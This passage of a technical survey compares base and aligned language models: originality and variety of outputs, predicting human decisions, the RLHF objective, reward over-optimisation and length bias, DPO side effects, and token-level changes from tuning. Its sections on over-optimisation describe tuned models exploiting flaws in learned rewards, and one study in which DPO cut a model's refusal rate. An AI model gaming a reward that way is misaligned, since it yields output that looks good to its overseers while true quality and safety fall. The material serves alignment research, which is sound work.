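| More original | 4 wins | 0 | 0 | −0.08 |
| More pleasant | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.34 |
| Preferred | 1 | 1 | 2 | – |

The base checkpoint wrote a third of the poems, so if all the poems were equally good, it would win any given contest with probability 1/3. Its chance of winning all four originality contests would be

(1/3)⁴ ≈ 1.2%

Its lead on originality is therefore unlikely to be luck. The other two rows are weaker evidence. A model with a one-in-three chance of winning each contest would win none of four about 20% of the time, and one preference win in four is close to what chance would give. The median rank of the base checkpoint's poems is better evidence about preference. It was 10.5 out of 15, where 8 is the middle, so raters generally liked the tuned models' poems better.

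The poems make the split easy to understand. The base checkpoint's winning coffee poem is about caffeine acting on receptors in the brain, an unusual subject but not a soothing one. All five of Llama Instruct's poems about sleep begin with "Softly". One of them won the contest for pleasantness, and another won for preference.

Which model is better at poetry therefore depends on the question asked. In this experiment, preference votes followed pleasantness more than originality. A developer who tuned a model on such votes would have little reason to expect more original poems.

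In reader studies, how AI poems compare with human ones also depends on the question asked. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Czech readers liked AI poems more than human ones (2.0 to 1.4) but rated them about equally imaginative (2.2 and 2.0). Ratings also depend on who readers believe wrote the poems. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), readers rated poems 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale when told that named poets, rather than an AI program, had written them.

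Variety can also fall while each answer improves. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) used a test that asks for ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. Across five pairs of models, instruction tuning raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4. But over 40 attempts, the number of different words a model used fell from 296 to 97, because the tuned models gave much the same list each time.

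### Three stages of one model on 18 tasks

Feng and colleagues compared the three stages of Tülu 3 8B on 18 tasks, including the poem task, where the base checkpoint came last. The base checkpoint led on five tasks, the instruction-tuned model on five and the final model on eight. The base checkpoint's five were BIG-Bench Hard and the first four tasks in this table.

| Task | Base checkpoint | Instruction-tuned | Final model |
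|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining from questions it can't answer | 62.9 | 49.4 | 44.4 |
| Variety of film reviews | 13.8 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| Random numbers (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Problems about graphs | 44.5 | 38.3 | 41.8 |
| General instructions | 14.5 | 52.4 | 57.5 |
| Poems | 24.6 | 49.5 | 77.7 |
| Declining unsuitable requests | 11.9 | 64.0 | 53.1 |

The abstention score rewards a model for declining a question it would get wrong and for answering one it would get right. A lead of 18.5 points on 178 questions is too large to be due to chance. But a weak model can do well on this measure by declining nearly everything, and the base checkpoint was weak on most of the knowledge tests. Feng and colleagues don't report how often each version abstained, so the lead may not mean that the base checkpoint was better at identifying the questions it would get wrong.

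For the film reviews, the researchers generated ten reviews of each of 200 films, converted them into numerical representations of their meaning, and averaged the distances between them. Any difference raises this measure, including text that is not a review. One method of combining the three models had the highest variety, 19.6, but one of the lowest scores on a test of truthfulness, 2.8. The tuned models' reviews were clearly more alike than the base checkpoint's, but some of the base checkpoint's variety may come from failed reviews.

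Decoding settings probably widened the gap. Feng and colleagues used a top-p of 0.7, so whenever one token had a probability above 70%, the software always picked it. This setting affects the most confident models most. It may also help explain why the instruction-tuned model did worst on random numbers in their test, although West and Potts had found it the most even of the tuned versions.

Prompting also affects how varied a base checkpoint's outputs are. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), three base checkpoints wrote varied metaphors when they simply continued a text. Examples in the prompt made their outputs more alike, and an assistant-style template made them the most alike. A prompt such as URIAL may therefore remove some of the variety that distinguishes a base checkpoint from its aligned version.

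*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that changing sampling settings could make stories from non-aligned models more varied but had little effect on preference-tuned ones. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised training alone can bring variety closer to that of the training data, whether that means increasing or reducing it.

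### Why the two poem results differ

Feng and colleagues took their poem task from West and Potts, yet their final model beat the base checkpoint 77.7 to 24.6. The two studies probably measured different things. Feng and colleagues do not specify how they scored the poems, but they list reward scores among their measures and describe their variety measure for film reviews separately. *MoCo* (2026), a later toolkit linked from the same project's code page, uses a reward model to score instruction following. If Feng and colleagues scored poems similarly, their result reflects predicted preference and agrees with West and Potts, whose raters also tended to rank the base checkpoint's poems low.

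West and Potts also discarded outputs that were not four lines long, so raters never saw the base checkpoint's failures to write a poem. Feng and colleagues describe no such filter. They also used the 8B model, while West and Potts chose the 70B models because those were much better at the task. An 8B base checkpoint with no examples in its prompt could easily lose points for not producing a poem.

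### Letting the stages take turns

Feng and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the three stages could work together. In their method, Switch Generation, a small language model chooses which stage writes the next 50 tokens of an answer. To train this small model, they let each stage continue a half-finished answer, completed each version 32 times with randomly chosen stages, and recorded which choice led to the best average score. The final model always writes the opening and closing segments.

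Training a switcher for each task raised the abstention score to 74.2, compared with 62.9 for the best single stage, and the BIG-Bench Hard score to 58.3, compared with 38.1 for the base checkpoint. Choosing the stage at random gave 53.1 on BIG-Bench Hard, so much of the gain there came from mixing the models rather than from the trained switcher. On 16 of the 18 tasks, some combination of stages beat the best single stage.

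On general instructions, however, the final model alone scored higher than every combination. This task is the closest to a preference benchmark, and including the earlier stages did not measurably improve the result.

### Predicting what people choose

A model can also be useful for predicting people's behaviour, for instance when economists want to try out an experiment before paying participants. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested 120 pairs of base and aligned models on 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. People bargained over money, negotiated a price, decided whether to trust a seller's claims, or played repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

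The models did not play or write anything. Each received the rules and the history of a game up to a person's decision, followed by the start of a structured answer, so that the next token would be the decision. The researchers then read off the probabilities:

p(accept) = P("accept") / [P("accept") + P("reject")]

If a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, its predicted chance of acceptance is 0.54 / 0.90 = 60%. In each pair, the model whose predictions correlated more strongly with the real decisions won. The researchers excluded a pair from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid decisions, or if both models predicted poorly.

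With each model in its usual prompt format, the base checkpoints won 213 comparisons and the aligned models won 22. Format explains some, but not most, of this lead. When both models received the same plain text, the base checkpoints still won by 5.0 to 1. When both received the aligned model's chat template, which the base checkpoint had not been trained on, the ratio was 5.3 to 1. The researchers also reworded the task, for example by asking the model to act as an observer or a selfish player. Across ten wordings, the base checkpoints won 959 of 1,003 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation.

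The base checkpoints needed the structured ending. With looser prompts, the probability they gave to valid decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%, which made the comparison impossible. The 235 main comparisons are also less independent than they look, since 97 involve models from the Qwen family.

### The first round and the rounds after it

The order changed when there was no history to learn from.

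| Decisions | Base checkpoint won | Aligned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Games played only once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The aligned models' first-round leads in negotiation and persuasion are small enough to be due to chance, but their leads in bargaining, one-shot games and lotteries are more convincing.

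Shapira and colleagues think that alignment gives models a normative bias, so that they predict what people approve of, or what theory recommends, rather than what people do. When a game is played only once, the two are often close. People's choices in the one-shot games correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the standard game-theory solution. The aligned models' predictions correlated with that solution at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for the base checkpoints. Over many rounds, people retaliate, bluff and build reputations, and raters might not endorse that behavior in an assistant's answer.

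The researchers add that a general loss of ability would have hurt the aligned models everywhere, which did not happen. They suggest the cause is distribution sharpening, in which training moves probability away from behaviour that raters disapprove of.

The base checkpoints may also be better at picking up a pattern from earlier rounds and continuing it. That would explain why they lead only once there is a history, whether or not people approve of the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues leave open how much the use of history contributes. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) somewhat supports this explanation, since it found that instruction-tuned models had trouble adjusting to examples in the prompt, while pretrained models were a strong baseline.

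### Confidence and disagreement

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares base and tuned models on Psych-201, a collection of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. In almost every direct comparison, the base checkpoint gave a higher probability to what participants did. The tuned models' top choices also matched participants' choices less often, which would not have happened if tuning had only made the models too confident.

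The average loss was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the loss grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the newer base checkpoints predicted people better than the older ones.

Tuning makes models better at predicting the answers of groups whose members mostly agree, but worse when opinion is more divided. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) used 20 datasets of surveys and experiments to test how well models predict the share of people who choose each option. It measured disagreement by entropy, from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 1, when people split evenly. Across 13 pairs of models, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people agreed. The gain shrank as disagreement grew and became a loss above an entropy of about 0.8, which for a question with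 two options is a split of roughly 76% to 24%.

Overall, the larger models scored better after tuning. Qwen2.5 72B scored 27.6 after tuning and 13.3 before, on a scale where 0 matches a uniform guess and 100 is perfect. To avoid favouring either kind of model, the researchers read token probabilities from the base checkpoints but had the tuned models state percentages in words, which suited the tuned models much better than token probabilities did. Shapira and colleagues read token probabilities from both, so their aligned models might have predicted people better if they had stated percentages instead.

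Training on human behaviour can improve these predictions. Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, predicted people's behaviour 0.28 standard deviations better than its base checkpoint on new tasks in Psych-201. It also beat its base checkpoint, Llama 3.1 70B, on SimBench, but it scored 8.5 while the ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 16.6. Centaur was strongest on questions where people disagreed, while the instruction-tuned version was strongest where they agreed.

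## Why optimising a reward can lower quality

A learned reward is a prediction of what people will like. Because the prediction contains errors, training can raise the reward while lowering quality. Whether it does depends on the errors and on how strongly the developers optimise.

### The objective and its solution

RLHF usually looks for the model with the highest value of

objective = Σ p(y) · r(y) − β · Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / p_ref(y) )

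The sums run over all possible answers y to a prompt. Here p(y) is the tuned model's probability of giving answer y, p_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, and r(y) is the learned reward. The reference model is normally the starting checkpoint.

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models assign the same probability to each answer and grows as their probabilities differ more. The weight β controls how strongly the objective penalises differences from the reference model.

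The best possible model under this objective is

p*(y) = p_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where Z is the sum of p_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = β · log( p*(y) / p_ref(y) ) + β · log Z. Putting that into the objective cancels p_ref and leaves

objective = β · log Z − β · Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / p*(y) )

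The first term is the same for every p. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between p and p*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The objective is therefore highest at p*.

Ideal training thus multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Halving β squares that factor, and so does doubling every reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out this equivalence in *Reward Bias Substitution*. The same β can therefore change the model a little with one reward model and a lot with another.

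DPO uses the same solution. It treats β · log( p(y) / p_ref(y) ) as the reward and fits it directly to the preference pairs.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a prompt, one of which is padded. The learned reward equals the true quality, except that the padded answer gets an extra 1.3 for its length.

| Answer | Reference probability | True quality | Learned reward |
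|---|---|---|---|
| Short and good | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Padded | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 0.5, the three weights are 0.5 · e² = 3.69, 0.2 · e³ = 4.02 and 0.3 · e⁰ = 0.30. Dividing by their sum, 8.01, gives the probabilities in the third row of the next table.

| Model | Short and good | Padded | Wrong | Expected quality | Expected learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
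| Reference model | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| β = 1 | 53% | 35% | 12% | 0.60 | 1.06 |
| β = 0.5 | 46% | 50% | 4% | 0.56 | 1.21 |
| β = 0.25 | 25% | 75% | 0.3% | 0.40 | 1.37 |

The learned reward rises all the way down the table, while quality peaks near β = 1 and falls below the reference model's once β is under about 0.44. At first, most of the probability being shifted comes from the wrong answer, so even shifting it to the padded answer improves quality. Once the wrong answer is rare, the padded answer can gain probability only from the good one, which lowers quality.

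Differentiating the solution gives the general rule:

d(expected quality) / d(1/β) = Cov( quality, learned reward )

Stronger optimisation improves quality as long as, among the answers the model currently gives, those with higher rewards tend to be better. The same rule applies to power sampling, with log-probability in place of the reward. If we track the learned reward instead of quality, the right-hand side is the reward's variance, which is never negative, so developers who watch only the reward see steady progress.

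### Four causes of a lower score

One possible cause is a flawed reward. Without the 1.3 bonus for length, the model at β = 0.25 would have an expected quality of 0.98.

Optimising too strongly can also lower quality. The flawed reward still improved the model at β = 1, but optimising further against the same reward made the model worse. A developer could avoid this by using a larger β or stopping earlier.

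A model can also lose points because its developers trained it for something the benchmark doesn't measure. Suppose the 1.3 is for a safety warning that the developers want in the answer, and the benchmark ignores such warnings. The score still falls from 0.54 to 0.40, even though the training worked as intended.

Finally, the benchmark may penalise something that the reward correctly favours. Suppose users value the longer answer at 1.5 and the benchmark deducts 1.3 for its length. User satisfaction then rises from 0.80 to 1.37, while the benchmark score again falls from 0.54 to 0.40. Hu and colleagues found a similar case in which the LC rate ranked detailed, relevant answers below answers that people liked less.

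The choice of judge can create the same mismatch. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five model judges and found that most preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. A model tuned on a preference for longer answers could lose points with a judge that prefers concise ones. All five judges preferred complete answers to truncated ones in at least 88% of cases, so they differ mainly over length that adds little.

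All of these versions of the example produce the same benchmark scores, so a drop in score is not enough to identify the cause.

### How much of a learned reward is length

The length bonus in the example simplifies a measured effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tuned LLaMA 7B models with PPO on three preference datasets. They grouped the answers from before and after tuning into 20-token length ranges and checked how much the reward had risen within each range.

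On WebGPT, a set of questions with human preferences, only 2% of the gain in reward came from within groups of answers of similar length. The rest came from writing longer answers. The within-group share was 27% for a set of synthetic dialogues and 53% for technical questions from Stack Exchange. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because PPO had lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230, which left few old and new answers of similar length to compare. With a stronger KL penalty, the within-group share on WebGPT was 15%.

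Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on how close they were to a target length. The table shows how often each tuned model beat its starting checkpoint, according to simulated human judges.

| Dataset | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight untuned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack Exchange | 58% | 59% | 57% |
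| Dialogues | 63% | 64% | 52% |

With 500 test prompts per dataset, the first two columns are indistinguishable. The last column makes the result harder to interpret. On WebGPT, the model trained on length alone beat the starting checkpoint with answers averaging 118 tokens, but the longest untuned answers, averaging 141 tokens, did not beat it, so the judges were not simply rewarding length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty prevented repetitive filler and pushed the model towards more descriptive writing. Without the penalty, the length-only model's win rate on WebGPT was 53%.

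They also tried to remove the reward model's length bias by balancing its training data for length. On WebGPT, this cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13. Accuracy at predicting preferences also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to guessing, because much of what the original reward model had learned was length.

Newer reward models vary more. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five of them pairs of correct and incorrect answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The correct answer was either concise (about 171 words) or padded (about 477 words). An older reward model picked the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer ones picked it less often when it was padded, so they sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy right one. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove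 the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

*PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic dataset for tuning, also reports only a mild length bias. Across 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each, reward and length correlated at 0.31, and the reward model chose the longest answer 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Length bias is therefore a plausible reason why a model tuned with older preference data might score below its base checkpoint, but researchers need to check for it in each reward model.

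Correcting for length can also lower quality. Lamparth and colleagues tuned Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels.

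Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because training moves from one flaw in the reward to another. This explanation is plausible because all five of Fein and colleagues' reward models, including the one used in the GRPO experiment, scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included an expression of doubt. A simpler possibility is that a model with limited space leaves out both its caveats and its reasoning.

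### Measured curves of over-optimisation

Measuring people's true preferences repeatedly during training is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised a language model against these, and tracked how the gold model's scores changed.

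The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting checkpoint, two formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

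The formulas also show when a model becomes worse than its starting checkpoint, which has a gold score of zero. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a / 2b and returns to zero at d = a / b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the score returns to zero at e² ≈ 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Training slightly past the peak therefore loses only part of the gain. The model falls below its starting checkpoint only if over-optimisation is severe or the reward is so poor that the peak comes almost at once.

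Larger reward models and more preference data raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the model moved from its starting point but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

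How far a model can safely move depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved that, in a simplified setting, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K passes log M, extra optimisation cannot use any more information about what people prefer, and it risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Data helps slowly. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%.

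Their proof assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from its choices. The peak gain closely followed the square root of log M with both best-of-n sampling and direct reweighting by exp(r / β). The data clearly ruled out growth in proportion to M or √M, but log M without the square root fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues did not train any language model on these rewards, so whether ordinary preference tuning follows the same law is still open.

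DPO has no separate reward model, yet its curves look similar. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. As KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted them well. Many runs that allowed large changes to the model performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

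The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, moved furthest from its starting checkpoint, and its quality began to decline almost immediately. Its implicit reward also depended more on answer length than the larger models' did. Correcting for length during training changed the curve but did not prevent the decline, so length was not the only flaw that training exploited.

### When DPO makes good answers less likely

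DPO's loss depends only on how the preferred answer changes relative to the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. These two tuned models have exactly the same loss:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Tuned model A | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Tuned model B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

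In model A, the preferred answer's probability doubles and the rejected answer's falls to 40% of its old value. In model B, the preferred answer's probability halves and the rejected answer's falls to a tenth. The ratio of the two changes is 5 in both models. DPO's loss on a preference pair depends only on this ratio, so it does not directly favour model A. The pair also contains no information about the other answers that gain probability in model B.

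Real models can behave like model B. In *Rethinking DPO* (2025), Cho, Oh and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO for 100 passes over a small sample, and the log-probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answer fell. They argue that the loss encourages this because it keeps shrinking as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the preferred answer's probability.

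Some decline in the probability of the preferred answers is normal during DPO. Developers often train the starting checkpoint on these answers first, so their probability is already high and almost any change lowers it. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates first improved as the preferred answers became less likely, then got worse past a certain point.

When training lowers the probability of the preferred answer, the harm depends on which answers become more likely instead. Razin, Malladi and colleagues studied this in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), using prompts that ask for a one-word reply. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but variants such as "yes" took its place, so the meaning stayed the same. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to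 0.01, and "Yes", which reverses the meaning, was among the words that gained most.

"No" and "Never" have similar internal representations, so lowering one tends to lower the other. What distinguishes them has little to do with refusing, and raising that difference can favour a word with the opposite meaning. For whole answers, Razin and colleagues measure the problem with a similarity score:

score = ⟨ h⁺, h⁻ ⟩ − ‖ h⁺ ‖²

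Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the preferred and rejected answers, respectively. The first term is large when h⁺ and h⁻ point in the same direction. Pairs with high scores reduced the probability of preferred answers the most.

The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Many of the pairs contained two similar refusals, so lowering the probability of one also lowered the probability of the other and made harmful answers more likely. Removing the pairs with the highest similarity scores prevented the drop, and worked better than adding ordinary supervised training on the preferred answers. Since judges usually mark refusals down, this kind of failure could raise a model's score on a preference benchmark.

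The effect on ordinary answers is less clear. Cho, Oh and colleagues also trained the small Qwen model under normal conditions and scored it on IFEval. The combined score was 23.0 after supervised training, 25.3 after DPO, and 27.2 after their own method, which limits the influence of the rejected answer. With 541 prompts, each increase is small enough to be chance. Falling probabilities are a warning sign, but they don't establish that a model's answers have become worse.

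### Limits set by the base model

The solution p* also limits how much a model can gain. It multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so an answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero. In the three-answer example, training at β = 0.25 multiplies the weight of the good answer by e⁴ ≈ 55 before rescaling. If that answer had started with a probability of one in a trillion, the trained model would still almost never give it.

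Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, worked out how this limit affects policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO. The analysis assumes that:

- training changes only the model's last layer
- each prompt has exactly one correct answer, N tokens long
- some setting of that layer ranks each correct next token above the alternatives by at least a margin γ
- the reward is 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise

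If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, training can raise that probability to 1 − ε using roughly

( 1/α + 1/ε ) / γ²

reward checks. With α = 0.01, the model finds a correct answer about once in 100 tries and can learn from it. If the model is only guessing among k possible tokens at each step, α is 1/kᴺ. For k = 32 and N = 128, that is about one in 10¹⁹³, and training would practically never see a reward.

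Average accuracy over many prompts therefore depends on the prompts that the base model handles worst. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved that getting well below the base model's own error rate can require exponentially many reward checks, and that in the worst case no other algorithm with the same reward does much better. If the reward checks every token, the model can correct one token at a time, so the number of checks needed grows with N · k (4,096 in the same example) instead of kᴺ.

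A synthetic experiment matched the theory. On four of the 32 kinds of prompt, the base model gave the correct answer with a probability below 10⁻¹². Training with a reward for complete answers never improved the model's answers to those four, but training that checked each token did.

Another experiment compared Qwen3-8B with its base checkpoint on 500 mathematics problems, with 64 attempts at each. The tuned model was more reliable overall, but each model failed all 64 attempts on some problems. These failures are weaker evidence, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem would fail all 64 attempts about half the time.

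Preference tuning does not meet these assumptions, because a request for advice has many acceptable answers and a reward model gives partial credit. The result is most relevant to training on mathematics or code, and it implies a limit on gains but does not imply losses. Such training mostly strengthens answers the base checkpoint could already give, so it is less surprising that a base checkpoint with better sampling can match the trained model.

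### Which reversals the theory predicts

The theory best fits cases where a tuned model's raw win rate rises but its length-controlled (LC) win rate falls, as happened with DPO on the half-billion-parameter Qwen model. That model's small size also fits the theory, since the smallest Pythia model depended most on length. However, it is unclear whether the Qwen model's preference data favoured long answers.

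Over-optimisation could also explain why the win rate of the Llama 3.2 1B model that Najafi and Fyshe trained with DPO fell with further training. It is a less certain explanation for why their smallest model lost so heavily, because a learning rate that is too high can damage a model without bringing it near the solution p*, which describes the end point of ideal training. Najafi and Fyshe chose the learning rate using accuracy at ranking preference pairs, which Rafailov and colleagues found predicts DPO win rates poorly or not at all.

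Pyatkin and colleagues trained a Tülu model on checkable constraints, and it lost AlpacaEval points because the training rewarded meeting those constraints, which has little effect on AlpacaEval scores. This is also why adding a preference reward recovered most of the loss.

The theory predicts that quality will rise and then fall, but not where the peak will be. *Learning Where It Matters* reports consistent gains, which would be expected if training stopped before the decline cancelled them. This would have been hard to predict from the formulas alone, because researchers estimate a and b from completed runs.

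Optimising a reward cannot explain every reversal, because some happened in training that used no reward. The drop in *AlpacaFarm* came from supervised training on the chosen answers, and instruction tuning alone lowered Tülu's scores on BIG-Bench Hard and at hide-and-seek.

The further loss at hide-and-seek after DPO is also puzzling. If raters don't care where the model hides, every hiding place has the same reward, and p* keeps the reference model's proportions. The implicit reward may, however, differ slightly between hiding places for no good reason. With β = 0.05, a difference of 0.2 between two hiding places would multiply the ratio of their probabilities by e⁴ ≈ 55.

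## What tuning changes in tokens and weights

A base checkpoint with a good prompt can perform nearly as well as a lightly tuned model, which suggests that tuning partly brings out abilities the model already had. Researchers have tested this by comparing the two models' choices token by token, leaving out parts of the training, and decomposing the weight changes.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

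The best-known version of this idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis, from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, tuning mainly teaches the model to continue a question as an assistant's answer instead of, say, a forum thread or an exam. If the hypothesis is right, a small number of examples should be enough to tune a model.

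"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this by training Meta's LLaMA 65B on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference tuning. Crowd-workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and text-davinci-003's in 65%. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples from another dataset.

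These percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, so GPT-4 won outright 57% of the time. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 on human feedback but started from a different base checkpoint, so LIMA's lead over it leaves open whether preference tuning would have improved LLaMA. The comparison with the model tuned on 52,000 examples is cleaner because both models share a base checkpoint. It suggests that the quality and variety of the examples matter more than their number, at least for answers that people judge by preference.

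### Comparing two models token by token

Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence before they designed the URIAL prompt. Their test works as follows:

1. The aligned model answers a question, always choosing its most likely next token.
2. For each position in this answer, the base checkpoint receives the question and everything the aligned model has written up to that point.
3. The base checkpoint ranks all possible next tokens by probability.
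4. The researchers record the rank of the token that the aligned model chose.

A position is called unshifted if the tuned model's token ranks first in the base checkpoint's predictions, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower. In a test of Llama 2 7B and its chat version on 1,000 questions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal.

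The shifted tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank" at the start of an answer, "However", the "1" that begins a list, or "sorry" and "cannot" in a refusal. Tokens that stated facts mostly did not shift. In one answer about Chihuahuas, the breed's name and most of the details about its size were also the base checkpoint's first choices. The two models differed most at the beginning of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's choice had an average rank better than five in the base checkpoint's predictions.

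Llama 2's chat version had both instruction tuning and RLHF. Lin and colleagues also tested Vicuna, a version of Llama 2 with instruction tuning only, and an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. Tuning shifted fewer than 8% of tokens in each of the three pairs, and many of the shifted words were the same across pairs. Instruction tuning alone can therefore produce this pattern. It is harder to tell what RLHF added, because Vicuna and the chat model were trained on different data.

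### What a few tokens can decide

Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment affects only a very small share of tokens. But in their test the base checkpoint always continues text written by the aligned model, so the test measures how well the checkpoint can carry on an assistant's answer, which is easier than starting one. They note that the opening "Thank you for asking! The" is enough to get a fluent answer from the base checkpoint. This supports the claim that the checkpoint already had the knowledge, but it also means a few opening tokens can determine whether the user gets an answer.

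A rough calculation shows how quickly the two models would part ways without this help. If they agreed at each position with an independent probability of 0.777, the chance that the base checkpoint would write the same first 20 tokens is

0.777²⁰ ≈ 0.6%

If disagreements were equally likely at every token, the first would come at the fourth or fifth token on average. It would come sooner because disagreements cluster at the start.

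Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) make a related objection in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, using an example from chess. A weak chess program may choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but it could be very hard to work out which of its other moves to change, and how.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, tested how much a few tokens matter by swapping them between models. The team compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, using two training recipes, SimpleRL and DAPO. With SimpleRL, the base and trained models gave almost identical probabilities at more than 98% of positions. The team then had one model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but took the next token from the other model wherever their probabilities differed by more than a set amount.

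| Main writer | Tokens taken from | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | SimpleRL model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL model | Base checkpoint | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base checkpoint | DAPO model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO model | Base checkpoint | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

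Replacing about 4% of the base checkpoint's tokens with ones chosen by the SimpleRL model tripled the checkpoint's accuracy. Where the two models differed, the SimpleRL model's first choice was among the base checkpoint's top three more than 90% of the time. Training can therefore change few tokens, mostly to ones that were already likely, and still have a large effect on what the model can do. The base checkpoint could not have made these changes alone, because the SimpleRL model determined both which tokens to replace and what to replace them with.

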